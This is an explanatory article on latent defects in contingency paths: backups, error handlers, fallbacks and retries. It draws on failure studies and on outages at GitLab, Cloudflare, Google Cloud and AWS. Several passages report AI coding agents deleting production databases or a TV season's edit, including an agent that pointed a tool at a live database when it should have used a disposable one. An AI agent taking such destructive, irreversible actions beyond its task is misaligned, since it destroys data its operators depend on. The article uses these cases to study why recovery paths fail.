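# Latent Defects in Rarely Used Error-Handling and Contingency Paths

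## What a contingency path is and why its defects stay hidden

Most engineered systems have contingency paths, which are code, equipment, procedures or branches of a plan used only when the normal course has failed. Examples include a program's code for handling a full disk, a chemical plant valve that should close when pressure climbs too high, and an airline crew's checklist for a failed engine. These paths matter far more than their running time suggests. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) traced 92% of the catastrophic failures in their sample to incorrect handling of errors that the software had explicitly signalled.

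The condition that starts a contingency path is its trigger. For the valve, the trigger is a pressure reading above a set limit. A demand is an occasion on which the plant actually needs the valve to close. Trigger and demand usually coincide, but if the pressure sensor sticks at a normal reading, the trigger does not occur even when there is a demand. A latent defect is one that has no visible effect until a demand occurs. For example, a valve that has rusted open looks like a sound one until it has to close.

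Two common sorts of contingency path in computing are the fallback and the failover. Jacob Gabrielson, an engineer at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, defines them by what takes over. A fallback uses a different mechanism to get the same result, as when airport staff write flight times on whiteboards when the display boards fail. A failover switches to another copy of the same mechanism, such as a second database server holding the same data.

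A simple case can carry most of these ideas. An AI agent has the job of moving a company's customer database to a new server, and the people responsible approve this plan in advance:

1. Take a snapshot (a complete copy) of the database.
2. Convert the data and load it into the new server.
3. Count the rows on both sides.
4. If the row counts match, switch the company's website to the new server. If the row counts differ, stop and restore the snapshot.

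The last sentence describes a contingency path. It is also a pre-approved branch, because people authorised it beforehand and the agent may carry it out without asking again. A difference in row counts triggers it, but a demand is any migration that has lost or damaged data. The trigger therefore misses some demands, such as a conversion error that garbles every phone number but leaves the counts equal.

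### Fault, error and failure

In everyday speech, "fault", "error" and "failure" mean nearly the same thing. Engineers mostly follow the definitions in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues. A fault is the cause of an error. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A failure is an event in which the service departs from correct service, which users or operators can notice.

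In the migration, the fault might be a mistyped folder name in the restore script. When the agent runs the script, it loads an empty folder, and the resulting error is a blank database marked as restored. The failure occurs when customers log in and find their accounts gone. Many errors never cause a failure. If the script checks that the restored database isn't empty before it reopens the website, customers see only a delay.

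A fault is dormant while it produces no error and becomes active when an input or condition triggers it. Avižienis and colleagues use "latent" for an error that exists but has not been detected. A latent defect can be either a dormant fault or an undetected error. The mistyped folder name is dormant because nobody has run the script. A nightly snapshot job that writes an empty file each time has an active fault, which stays hidden because nobody opens the files.

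### Why use exposes defects

Suppose a programming mistake makes 1 in every 1,000 executions fail. On a path that runs a million times a day, it causes about 1,000 failures a day, the first within a minute and a half on average. Users complain, programmers look at the logs, and someone fixes the code.

The same mistake is much less likely to appear in a branch that runs only four times a year. A defect that strikes with probability *p* on each execution has a probability of 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* of appearing at least once in *n* executions. This branch runs 40 times in ten years, so a defect that strikes 1 execution in 1,000 has a probability of 1 − 0.999^40, or about 4%, of appearing in that time. The average wait for its first appearance is 250 years. Even a defect that strikes 1 execution in 100 has only a 33% chance of appearing in ten years.

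The regularly used code and the contingency path were equally defective at release. Regular use exposed defects in the first, and developers fixed them, but those in the contingency path remained. Age is therefore poor evidence that a contingency path works, since ten years without trouble may mean that it ran 40 times or not at all.

The sum assumes that each execution is an independent draw with the same odds, which is often untrue of real systems. Avižienis and colleagues note that most of the faults left in large, complex software depend on intricate combinations of internal state and outside requests, which occur rarely and are hard to reproduce. Such a combination can occur during an emergency. Gabrielson of AWS gives the example of a program that requests memory from the operating system and, if the request fails, tries a second method of getting it. A tester can easily simulate the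 failed request. But in real use the request fails because the whole machine is short of memory, and the second method has to work under that shortage. Forty rehearsals on a healthy machine would reveal little about whether it can.

Many defects also cause failures far more often than 1 time in 1,000. The mistyped folder name causes one every time. The first execution will reveal it, but if that execution is a real demand, the company will find the defect when it has already lost its data and has nothing to restore. A quick fix may also be difficult by then. Gabrielson points out that years can pass before a fallback runs, and that the people who wrote it will probably have forgotten how it worked.

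### Three ways a path can be bad when needed

*The path was wrong from the start.* In the migration, suppose the company keeps the snapshot on the same storage volume as the database, and the restore procedure begins by wiping that volume. The branch reads sensibly and people approve it, but it could never have worked, because the wipe deletes the snapshot. This could happen on Railway, a cloud hosting service whose documentation warns that wiping a volume deletes all of its backups and recommends a separate export of the data for that case.

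One of Railway's customers, PocketOS, met the problem in April 2026, when an AI coding agent deleted its production volume. The founder, Crane, complained that the backups were deleted too, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that the deletion cascaded and made the backups look unavailable, but that the company later recovered the data. It also describes a second gap. A person who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but the agent used the programming interface, where deletion was immediate and there was no way to undo it. Railway has since added an undo there.

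*It has deteriorated.* The branch was right and worked in rehearsal, but some part of it has since decayed. For example, the disk that holds the snapshots may have filled up, or the password that the restore script uses may have expired. A reviewer who rereads the plan will find nothing wrong, because the plan itself hasn't changed.

*The conditions the path was written for have changed.* The snapshot is intact and the script runs as written. But when people approved the plan, the company closed its website during migrations, and it now takes orders through the night. Restoring the snapshot therefore erases every order placed after the agent took it, a loss the plan's authors would never have approved.

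A well-known example of a change breaking idle code comes from the trading firm Knight Capital. Its order-routing software contained an old function called Power Peg, which split a large order into smaller ones and used a running count of shares to determine when to stop. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step to an earlier point in the code and did not retest Power Peg afterwards, according to the SEC order quoted in *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure*. The SEC found that the move had made the function defective, but the defect had no effect for seven years, until the function ran on 1 August 2012. Knight placed millions of unintended trades within 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Power Peg was a disused feature, not a contingency path, but a change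 can break a rarely used branch in the same way.

A smaller case from July 2026 more closely resembles the migration. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, relays a developer's Reddit post about an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5. The agent gave a database tool the address of the live database where it should have given that of a disposable one. The tool emptied all 22 tables and began to rebuild them from a folder of outdated migration scripts. Two tables, one for blog posts and one for access keys, were not restored because the scripts predated them.

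These three conditions call for different checks. A full rehearsal on the day of approval can catch a branch that was wrong from the start, but it cannot catch a password that expires the next year, so someone has to repeat it. Even then, a weekly test that restores the snapshot to a spare server will keep passing after the company starts taking orders at night, because the spare server has no orders to lose. To find that defect, a person or a test has to check whether restoring is still the right action.

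Real systems can suffer from all three at once. On 31 January 2017 an engineer at GitLab, which hosts software projects, tried to repair a standby database and deleted the main one by mistake. About 300 GB had gone before the engineer stopped the command a second or two later. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) lists what the staff found when they turned to their recovery procedures:

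- The standby copy had fallen behind that evening, and engineers had already wiped it in order to rebuild it. It had deteriorated within hours of the demand.
- The daily backup job used version 9.2 of its export tool on a version 9.6 database, so it stopped with an error each time and the backup store was empty. If the job had worked while the database ran the older version, which the postmortem does not say, this is a case of a changed world.
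- Disk snapshots, a third line of defence, had never been switched on for the database servers, because staff assumed that the other procedures were sufficient.

The backup job sent emails about its errors, but the receiving mail server rejected them because they lacked a required form of authentication. GitLab restored its data from a copy that an engineer had happened to make about six hours earlier for a load test. It still lost roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 user accounts.

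### Active failures and latent conditions

The engineer's mistake and the dead backups are different kinds of cause. The standard account of the difference comes from the psychologist James Reason. In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, Reason (1990) looked at disasters that included Bhopal, Chernobyl and the capsizing of the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise at Zeebrugge. Active failures are errors and violations with an immediate bad effect, usually committed by front-line workers such as pilots or control-room staff. Latent failures are decisions or actions whose damage may lie dormant for a long time, until they combine with some local trigger. Their most likely sources are designers, managers and maintenance staff. Reason compared latent failures to "resident pathogens", germs that a body carries without falling ill.

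An industry analysis of 180 significant events at nuclear plants, reported in 1983 and 1984, identified 387 root causes. Reason estimated that operators initiated only about 8% of them. Most of the rest came from maintenance or from decisions made higher in the organization.

Ten years later, Reason (2000), in *Human error*, wrote that the decisions behind latent *conditions* may be mistaken but need not be. The company that began taking orders at night is an example, since nobody there did anything foolish. Latent conditions can provoke mistakes at the workplace, for instance through time pressure or understaffing, and they can leave long-lasting holes in the defences. Latent defects in contingency paths are holes of this kind. Reason pictured the defences as slices of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. An accident gets through when the holes in many slices briefly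 line up, as they did at GitLab.

On this view, it is more useful after an accident to ask why the defences failed than who blundered. Public explanations often focus on the person instead. In October 2026 an AI agent reportedly deleted the finished edit of a Swedish television season, and a failed backup system left no way to recover it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed "the human factor", which may well explain the deletion but does not explain why the backup failed.

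Reason also offered an explanation for why organisations leave such holes open. Spending on production brings quick, clear feedback, while the feedback from spending on safety is intermittent, often deceptive, and may become compelling only after an accident. The exposure problem therefore affects budgets too, because a manager who hears nothing about a backup can't tell whether it works. GitLab's staff said they never tested their backups because no one owned the procedure.

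It is less certain how far people can find latent conditions in advance. In 1990 Reason called the pathogen idea "far from being a workable theory" and accepted that it would be of little value if investigators could recognise latent failures only in hindsight. In a 2000 article, Reason wrote more firmly that people can identify and remedy latent conditions before an accident, but did not measure how often they succeed.

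Running a contingency path more often makes its defects more likely to appear, and for some paths this is practical. GitLab's handbook now describes automatic daily tests that restore the company's database backups. Ten years of daily tests would run the restore path about 3,650 times. A defect that appears in 1 of every 1,000 runs on average would then have a 97% chance of appearing at least once, provided that the test checks the restored data and somebody receives the error message.

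## Error-handling code in distributed systems: what studies of failures found

Open-source projects keep public records of their bugs, so researchers can study how error-handling code fails in practice. Yuan and colleagues used these records to examine five systems that store or process data across a cluster of machines, called nodes. Cassandra, HBase and Redis are databases, HDFS is a file system, and Hadoop MapReduce divides large computations among nodes. All five are designed to keep running when nodes fail.

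The projects had 17,216 reported failures between them. The team kept serious ones from 2010 or later and discarded those reported by the person assigned to fix them, since these had probably occurred in testing. It then picked 198 at random, about 40 per system. Two people examined each failure separately before agreeing on a diagnosis, and the team reproduced 73. It classed 48 of the 198 as catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost normal access to the system or lost their data.

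### What went wrong in the catastrophic failures

In 44 of the 48 catastrophic failures (92%), the software signalled a non-fatal error, and the code that received the signal handled it incorrectly. The original fault might have been a broken machine, a wrong setting or a bug. In all but one case, the programmers had anticipated the error and written a check for it.

In three of the four remaining cases, servers wrongly sent out fatal errors, which shut down all the client programs. The fourth was a severe slowdown after a bug disabled a cache of network addresses.

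Bad error handling played a part in only 25% of the 150 non-catastrophic failures, or about 38 of them. Across the whole sample, roughly 82 failures involved bad error handling, and 44 of these (54%) were catastrophic, compared with four (3%) of the 116 or so failures without it.

The team sorted the bad handlers by how hard it would have been to find the mistake. The percentages are shares of all 48 catastrophic failures:

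- **Trivial mistakes (35%).** In 25% the handler ignored the error, or did nothing except write a line in a log. In 8% it shut down the whole cluster over a minor error, because the programmer had written it to catch too many kinds of error. In 2% it contained a note such as "TODO" where the code should have been.
- **Mistakes that any test of the handler would expose (23%).** Recognising these in the code takes some knowledge of the system, but the handler fails every time the faulty lines run. A set of tests with full statement coverage, meaning that it executes every line at least once, would have revealed them.
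- **Complex bugs (34%).** The handler worked for the situations its programmers had in mind but not for the one that occurred.

One of the cluster shutdowns happened in HDFS. The nodes that hold the data are called DataNodes, and a central NameNode keeps track of which node holds what. Each DataNode has to register with the NameNode, using code like this:

```
try {
  namenode.registerDatanode();
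} catch (Throwable t) {
  System.exit(-1);
}
```

HDFS is written in Java, where code signals an error by "throwing" an exception and a "catch" block handles it. The developers wanted a DataNode to shut down if it was running the wrong version of the software, an error that has its own exception. But they wrote the handler to catch "Throwable", which covers every exception in the language. When a glitch in the NameNode produced a different exception, every DataNode caught it and shut down. The developers fixed this by adding a separate handler that retries after that exception. Yuan and colleagues point out that the broad handler is still there, so a new kind of exception in a later version could bring the cluster down again.

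A case of an ignored error comes from HBase, which divides each table into regions and splits a region in two when it grows too large. The splitting code deletes the old region's entry from a central index and then creates entries for the two new ones. In the failure, an unreliable file system caused an exception partway through:

```
try {
  split(..);
} catch (Exception ex) {
  LOG.error("split failed..");
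}
```

The handler logged its message and the program continued. By then the old region's entry was gone and the new entries did not exist, so users could no longer access the data. The developers fixed this by adding one line that retries the split. A short test would be unlikely to reach this handler by chance, because HBase doesn't split anything until a table grows past the threshold.

The 23% includes an HBase handler that takes down the entire cluster if a region already has the status "opened". This happens only if a server dies at a particular moment while it is taking over a region and another server opens the region instead. Ordinary testing would almost never produce that sequence, but a tester who forced the exception would see the cluster stop on the first attempt.

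A single client computer with faulty memory triggered a complex bug in HDFS. HDFS stores several copies of each block of data, along with a checksum, a short number calculated from the contents. The client read a block, got the wrong checksum because of its own memory, and reported the copy as corrupt. It then did the same for the other copies. The NameNode accepted the reports without checking the copies and marked the block as unrecoverable. The client repeated this for almost every block it read, and all other clients lost access to intact data. The handler's logic is sound when one disk has gone bad. A test that ran every line of it would not have revealed the problem unless the test also simulated a client that wrongly reported every copy as corrupt.

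### Why the mistakes survived testing

These projects already used automated tests, bug-finding tools and, in Hadoop's case, a framework for injecting errors. Yuan and colleagues found that 77% of all 198 failures needed more than one event, such as a write followed by the start of a new node. The order of events mattered in 88% of those. 38% of the failures occurred only in systems that had been running for a long time. A tester who starts the system and injects errors at random has little chance of hitting the right sequence.

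However, most of the failures are easy to reproduce once somebody knows the sequence of events. Three nodes are enough to reproduce 98% of them, and 74% happen every time the events occur in that order. The team judged that a unit test, an automated test of one part of a program, could reproduce 77%. It therefore recommends working backwards from each error handler to a test that reaches it. It also built a checker called Aspirator, which searches code for the trivial mistakes.

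Comments in the code suggest why programmers leave handlers unfinished. An empty handler in HBase carried the comment "Will never happen", but a timestamp large enough to overflow could cause the exception. In CloudStack, which manages cloud servers, a programmer had written "Why this can happen? Ask God not me." Deadlines also matter, since a release can go out on time with an empty handler but not with a missing feature. The researchers found five empty handlers in Aspirator itself, which they had added only to make the code compile.

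### How far the 92% can be trusted

Of the 48 catastrophic failures, 21 came from HBase, which had 41 failures in the sample, and 2 came from Cassandra, which had 40. HBase alone does not explain the finding that bad error handling accounted for 92% of catastrophic failures. Even if all four exceptions came from outside HBase, bad error handling would still account for 23 of the other 27 cases, or 85%. The breakdown by type of mistake is less secure, because one project's habits could explain many of the trivial mistakes. Habits differ between projects, and Cassandra's programmers mostly pass exceptions up to a few top-level handlers, which Yuan and colleagues consider good practice. The 92% is also uncertain because it rests on only 48 cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 80% to 97%.

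A more serious limit is that a handler that works produces no bug report, so the sample leaves out the many errors that software catches and handles correctly, as the researchers acknowledge. Suppose a cluster's handlers deal properly with 10,000 errors in a year and mishandle one, which brings the cluster down. A study of catastrophic failures would find faulty error handling in 100% of cases, although the handlers worked 99.99% of the time. The 92% is the share of catastrophic failures that involved a bad handler, and the chance that a given handler is bad can't be calculated from it.

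A high share is also partly to be expected, because these systems are designed to survive the loss of a node. An ordinary fault will therefore seldom stop a whole cluster unless the recovery code also fails.

Yuan and colleagues also raise the objection that error handlers can call so much of the surrounding program that almost any bug might count as incorrect error handling. They reply that many of the bugs are visible in the handler blocks alone, and that HDFS has only 2,652 such blocks. This reply is convincing for the trivial mistakes and for those that any test of the handler would expose, which together make up 58% of the catastrophic failures. It is less convincing for the complex bugs. In the faulty-memory case, for instance, the mistake lay in how the NameNode decided which reports to trust, which some programmers would call ordinary logic. The 58% figure is therefore more reliable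 than the total that includes the complex bugs.

The sample also comes entirely from bug trackers. The team did not search forums, where users are more likely to discuss wrong settings, so it draws no conclusions about how common different initial faults are.

Yuan, Luo and colleagues published their analysis of the failures, so others can check the diagnoses. Their paper, *An Analysis of Production Failures in Distributed Data-intensive Systems*, reports that HBase's developers discussed it and began to address the problems it described.

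An older study that Yuan and colleagues cite found a similar pattern with lower figures. In IBM's MVS operating system between 1986 and 1989, incorrect error recovery caused 21% of field failures and 36% of high-impact ones.

### Why other studies report lower percentages

In their 2008 paper *EIO*, Gunawi, Rubio-González and colleagues counted error-handling mistakes by searching the source code of Linux, without waiting for anything to fail. Linux is mostly written in C, where a function usually reports trouble by returning an error code, which its caller can ignore. The code EIO, for example, means that a disk or other device failed to read or write.

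The team wrote a program that traced 34 common error codes through Linux's file systems and three major storage drivers. Of the 9,022 function calls that these codes passed through, 1,153 (13%) discarded the code. The count was lenient because the program treated any check of a code as handling it, even if nothing useful followed. But discarding some of the codes was probably harmless.

Programmers neglected write errors far more often than read errors, in 19.6% of calls against 4.3%. Many of the omissions may have been deliberate, because about 871 of the 1,153 were calls to functions whose error codes most callers ignored. The researchers suspected a deeper design problem. The ext3 file system, for instance, ignored some failed writes because it had no way to recover from them.

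One of the discarded error codes was in a contingency path. After a crash, Linux replays a journal of recent changes to return the disk to a consistent state. The function that does this ignored the error code for failed writes, so when the team made disk writes fail on purpose, the recovery failed without reporting an error.

In the distributed systems, by contrast, programmers had nearly always checked the error. Four of the five systems are written in Java, whose compiler rejects a program that leaves certain exceptions unhandled but accepts an empty handler.

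In *What Bugs Live in the Cloud?* (2014), Gunawi, Hao and colleagues reviewed 3,655 important issues in six systems, four of which Yuan and colleagues also studied. Error handling made up 18% of the software bugs, behind logic errors at 29%. The 18% is far below the 92% that Yuan and colleagues found because the review included bugs that only slowed a system down or made one operation fail. Gunawi and colleagues also noticed that background procedures, such as adding a node to a cluster, tend to get less testing than everyday reads and writes, and often contain bugs that leave copies of the data inconsistent.

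*Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?* (Gunawi, Hao and colleagues, 2016) covers 597 outages at 32 commercial internet services between 2009 and 2015, drawn from news stories and the companies' own reports. These sources gave no cause for 355 of the outages. Software bugs made up 15% of the known causes. However, the researchers had no separate category for error handling, and they counted a cause as a software bug only where a report explicitly mentioned a bug or software error.

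The study's case descriptions are more useful here than its percentages. It examined why services with so much spare equipment still go down, and concluded that recovery requires the service to detect the failure, the failover code to work, and the backup to be sound. It describes failures of each kind. In one outage, monitoring missed a memory leak until it had crashed the system. In another, a controller failed to synchronise the backup generators after a power cut. In a third, the main and backup network devices had the same memory bug, so switching between them could not help.

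The lowest figure comes from AI services. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined severe incidents at Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's GPT models, from June 2020 to February 2024. Bugs in exception handling caused 6.3% of them. In one example, a customer's invalid model produced an error during deployment, the code discarded the exception, and the invalid model stayed in place and answered requests. Infrastructure problems such as worn-out processors caused 27.2% of the incidents, and configuration problems caused 24.5%. The number of incidents is confidential under Microsoft's policy, so readers cannot tell how precise these percentages are.

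| Study | What the percentage is a share of | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | 48 catastrophic failures in five distributed systems | 92% involved wrong error handling |
| Yuan and colleagues | 150 other failures in the same systems | 25% involved wrong error handling |
| Gunawi and colleagues (2008) | 9,022 function calls in Linux | 13% discarded an error code |
| Gunawi and colleagues (2014) | Software bugs among 3,655 issues in six systems | 18% were error-handling bugs |
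| Gunawi and colleagues (2016) | Known causes of 597 public outages | 15% were software bugs of any kind |
| Chen and colleagues | Severe incidents in Microsoft's generative-AI services | 6.3% came from exception-handling bugs |

The 92% and 6.3% in the table differ partly because the teams used different denominators, so the gap doesn't show that error handling has improved. Chen and colleagues included hardware breakdowns, operators' mistakes and customers' misuse, and only 21.5% of their incidents came from code bugs. Exception handling accounts for 6.3% of all their incidents but about 29% of those caused by code bugs.

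The teams also attributed failures to different points in the chain of events. Suppose a processor breaks, the software signals an error, and a bad handler turns this into an outage. Yuan and colleagues would count the case under error handling, whatever the initial fault. Chen and colleagues assigned each incident one main cause and might well have chosen infrastructure. The same incident could therefore count toward the 92% but not the 6.3%.

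### Cloudflare, 5 December 2025

Percentages give little sense of how a defect can stay hidden in a path that engineers use and trust. An outage at Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic between websites and their visitors, is a good example, and the company published the faulty code. According to Cloudflare (2025), it happened as follows:

1. Researchers had disclosed a serious security hole in React, a widely used tool for building websites. Cloudflare's firewall inspects incoming requests for attacks, and to protect more customers, engineers began to raise the amount of each request that it holds in memory from 128 KB to 1 MB. They released this change gradually.
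2. They noticed that an internal tool for testing new firewall rules could not cope with the larger size. Customers did not depend on the tool, so the engineers decided to switch it off.
3. They did this with a kill switch, a mechanism for quickly disabling a rule that misbehaves. It works through a configuration system that sends changes to every server within seconds.
4. Each firewall rule has an action, such as "block" or "log". The testing tool depended on a rule with the action "execute", which runs a further set of rules. Nobody had ever applied the kill switch to a rule of this type.
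5. The kill switch worked as intended, and the servers skipped the rule. But a later piece of code, which gathers the results, saw the action "execute" and looked for the results of the further rules. They did not exist, because the rules had not run. The program stopped with an error, and visitors received an error page.

The change went out at 08:47 UTC and reached the whole network by 08:48. Automatic alerts led staff to declare an incident at 08:50. They reversed the change at 09:11, and service was back to normal a minute later. The outage affected customers who used both an older version of Cloudflare's software and its standard set of firewall rules. These customers accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare serves.

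The code had assumed for many years that every "execute" rule has results. This fault stayed latent because engineers had never applied the kill switch to an "execute" rule, although such rules ran routinely. They had used the switch several times in earlier incidents, following the same written procedure as this time, so anyone who counted past uses would have judged it well proven.

Full statement coverage might not have caught the defect, because the faulty line runs without trouble whenever an "execute" rule does its normal work. A test of that rule would have executed the line and passed. To find the defect, a tester would have needed to try the kill switch on each type of rule. A different programming language could also have prevented it. Cloudflare's newer software is written in Rust, which requires programmers to handle values that may be missing, and the error did not occur there.

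The engineers were using an emergency mechanism for convenience, and could reverse the change once they understood the problem. If they had first used it on an "execute" rule that was itself causing harm, they would have had to choose between leaving the harmful rule running and causing an outage by disabling it. Surfing Complexity's blog post *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) defends kill switches but observes that every feature added for reliability also adds complexity, and with it new ways to fail. Cloudflare had a longer outage on 18 November, and was still working on gradual releases for this kind of change when the December outage occurred.

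### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

Even new code paths can contain latent defects. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page run by Ventrata, a Google customer, reproduces Google's report on an outage caused by two-week-old code. The code belonged to Service Control, which checks whether each request to Google Cloud is authorised and within the customer's quota.

On 29 May, Google added a new kind of quota check to Service Control and released it region by region. Companies release software this way to catch a defect in one region before it reaches the others. But the new code could run only after a certain kind of policy change, and nobody made such a change during the release, so the defect reached every region undetected. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (2025) compares the release to laying land mines across regions.

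At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, a policy change with some blank fields entered the database. Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds. The new code tried to use the missing values and had no error handling for that case, so Service Control crashed, restarted and crashed again in every region. Google wrote that it would have caught the problem in its test environment, called staging, if it had put the code behind a feature flag, which turns new code on for a few projects at a time.

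The quota check was itself an ordinary feature, but it lacked a contingency path for handling blank fields. The engineers had included one precaution, a "red button" that turned the new check off. They found the cause within 10 minutes, had the button ready after about 25 and had applied it everywhere within 40. Most regions then recovered, but one of the largest took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes, because the restarting programs overloaded the database they relied on.

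The outage also disabled the service that Google uses to tell customers about outages, so Google posted its first notice about an hour after the crashes began. Some customers ran their own monitoring on Google Cloud and lost that too, which left them with no warning.

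## Fallbacks and recovery actions that make a failure worse

The Cloudflare and Google outages both came from a mistake in the code. A contingency path can also do harm when it runs as its programmers intended. Some paths add work to a system that is already short of capacity. Others carry out the right action for a situation that the software has wrongly detected.

### Amazon's outage of about 2001

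Around 2001, Amazon's retail website began to show up-to-date shipping speeds beside its products. The data sat in a supply-chain database, and since some pages listed 25 or more products, the database couldn't keep up with the queries. Engineers therefore gave each web server a cache, a separate program that kept recent answers in memory. They also wrote a fallback, which Gabrielson of AWS describes. In outline, it worked like this:

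```
if the cache is working:
    get the shipping speed from the cache
otherwise:
    get the shipping speed from the database
```

The fallback worked for several months. Then the caches all failed at around the same time, and every web server queried the database directly. The database locked up under the load. The web servers' processes were all waiting for its answers, so the site could not serve any pages. Amazon's warehouses depended on the same database, and they stopped work worldwide until engineers fixed the problem.

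Without the fallback, customers would have seen pages with no shipping speeds. The harm came from many web servers using the fallback at once. A test that switched off one cache would not have revealed the danger, because one server's queries added little to the database's work.

Gabrielson gives this outage as one reason AWS almost never uses fallbacks in its services. Fallbacks are hard to test, since a realistic test has to reproduce an overload across many machines. They can also fail, and they can spread an outage to systems that were working. Gabrielson also questions the logic of having a fallback. If direct queries were more reliable than the cache, Amazon had no reason to build the cache, and if they could overload the database, relying on them when the cache failed was dangerous.

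That last argument is weaker against a fallback that does less work than the normal path. The web servers could have left the shipping speeds blank, which would be a poor everyday design but would have put no load on the database. Gabrielson's evidence also comes mainly from the experience of Amazon's engineers, who would have no outage to remember when a fallback worked. The 2001 case is strong evidence only against fallbacks that draw on a shared resource and can all start together.

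### Why an outage can outlast its cause

An overload usually ends when its cause does. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) describes a class of outages that continue after the cause is gone. In these outages, a feedback loop keeps the system busy but completing almost no useful work.

A cache can produce such a loop. The figures below come from an example that Huang, Magnusson and colleagues give in *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (2022):

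1. A database can answer 300 requests a second. A cache in front of it answers 90% of all requests, so the website can serve 3,000 a second and pass only 300 to the database.
2. The cache restarts and is empty. All 3,000 requests now go to the database.
3. The database falls so far behind that requests time out. The web servers fill the cache with answers from the database, and since few answers arrive in time, the cache stays empty.
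4. The cache is working again, but the database still receives ten times the load it can handle.

Researchers call the restart the trigger of a metastable failure. In their usage, a trigger is the event that starts the overload, which is broader than the condition that starts a contingency path. Repairing the cache removes the trigger but leaves the loop running. To break the loop, operators have to turn away about nine requests in ten, which engineers call load shedding, until the database can answer the rest and the cache fills up.

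Before the restart, the website was in what Bronson and colleagues call a vulnerable state. It handled its normal load without trouble, but a large enough shock could tip it into the loop. Huang and colleagues calculate how much spare capacity would rule this out. A system will always recover once the trigger has gone if its normal load is below

C / (w_L × w_C)

where C is its normal capacity, w_L is the most by which the feedback can multiply the load, and w_C is the most by which it can divide the capacity. Suppose a service can handle 900 requests a second and its clients retry each failed request at most twice. Retries can then triple the load, so w_L is 3. If nothing reduces the capacity, w_C is 1, and the service is safe below 300 requests a second. The owner has to pay for three times the capacity that customers normally use. If clients may retry without limit, no level of load is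 safe.

Operators often choose to run above the safe level because it is much cheaper. They may still avoid a metastable failure if the shock is small or if they remove it before the feedback grows too far. One Cassandra database cluster was using only 10% to 30% of its capacity when a large shock hit, and it recovered on its own once the shock ended.

Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and found 21 outages that were definite or plausible metastable failures. They add one from inside Twitter, where a growing queue used up memory, so the program spent more time freeing memory and the queue grew further. Retries sustained more than half of the public cases. The longest outage lasted over three days. Because the team was looking for metastable failures, the 21 cases can't be used to estimate how common they are. The team also found that metastable failures caused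 at least 4 of 15 major AWS outages in a decade, which is a better guide to their frequency, although 15 is a small sample.

### How retries multiply

A retry, which runs only when the first attempt has failed, is one of the simplest contingency paths. It works well against brief, random faults such as a lost network message, but it causes trouble when several layers of a system all retry.

Suppose a shopper's phone app calls a website, the website calls an order service, and the order service calls a database. The app, the website and the order service each make up to three attempts. If the database is down, the order service calls it three times and reports a failure. The website then tries the order service twice more, bringing the total to nine database calls. The app then calls the website twice more, with the same result each time, so one tap on the screen causes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 calls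 to the database.

Retries multiply the load much less while some calls still succeed, because the layers stop retrying after a success. If each call to the database independently fails with probability *p*, the average number of calls per tap is (1 − *p*^27) / (1 − *p*). This is about 2 when half the calls fail, 9.4 when 90% fail, and 27 when all of them do. Retries therefore add the most load when the database is least able to handle it. If only the app retried, the maximum would be three calls per tap.

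Mehan and Saluja (2026), in *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems*, studied how programmers configure retries by searching 200 popular open-source Python projects, and detected retry code in 23 (11.5%). To see how much the search had missed, they examined 30 of the other 177 projects in full and found retry code in 10. Applying that rate to all 177 suggests that about 41% of the 200 projects contain retry code, with an interval from 28.5% to 56.8%. Most of the missed code was hand-written loops.

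The 23 projects contained 113 retry configurations. In 31% of these, the program retried immediately, with no pause for the other service to recover. Of the 73 configurations that specified a limit, 44% allowed more than five retries. Only one of the 113 used jitter, a random variation in the delay that keeps clients from all retrying at the same time. None of the projects coordinated its retries with those of other services.

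These percentages cover only the retry code that the search could detect. Three projects supplied 44% of the configurations, so a few teams' habits strongly affect the totals. The sample also has no projects written mainly in Go or Java, which are common for this kind of software.

Mehan and Saluja also simulated a chain of five services running at half their capacity. When 60% of requests failed in three of the services, 55.4% of requests succeeded without retries and 41.5% succeeded with up to three retries, even with increasing, randomized delays between attempts. Retries took up queue places that new requests could have used. The load rose by only 34%, rather than the tenfold increase their formula predicted, mainly because the simulated services rejected requests once their queues were full. A circuit breaker, which stops all calls to a service for a while after too many failures, kept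 the success rate within about one percentage point of the result without retries.

An experiment on real cloud services supports the simulation. In *RetryGuard*, Tavori, Bremler-Barr and colleagues (2025) raised the request rate to an AWS application by 200%. The database took nearly 20 minutes to expand to the new load, and in that time retries increased the application's average response time by up to 2,000%. The excess delay did not appear when the team repeated the test with retries switched off. The finding applies to shortages that last for minutes. A retry is still usually the right response to a fault that clears in a fraction of a second.

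### AWS, October 2025

On 19 October 2025, a defect in one AWS service led to an outage of more than 14 hours in the company's Northern Virginia region. Most of the outage came after engineers had repaired the original fault. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* gives the sequence of events in Pacific time.

The first failure was in DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find it through DNS, the internet's address directory. For resilience, AWS ran three independent copies of the program that updates DynamoDB's directory entries. One copy fell far behind and overwrote a new set of addresses with an old one. A second copy, which was clearing out old sets, then deleted the set that had just been put into use. This left DynamoDB's directory entry empty at 11:48 p.m., and the automatic system could not repair it. Engineers restored the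 addresses by 2:25 a.m.

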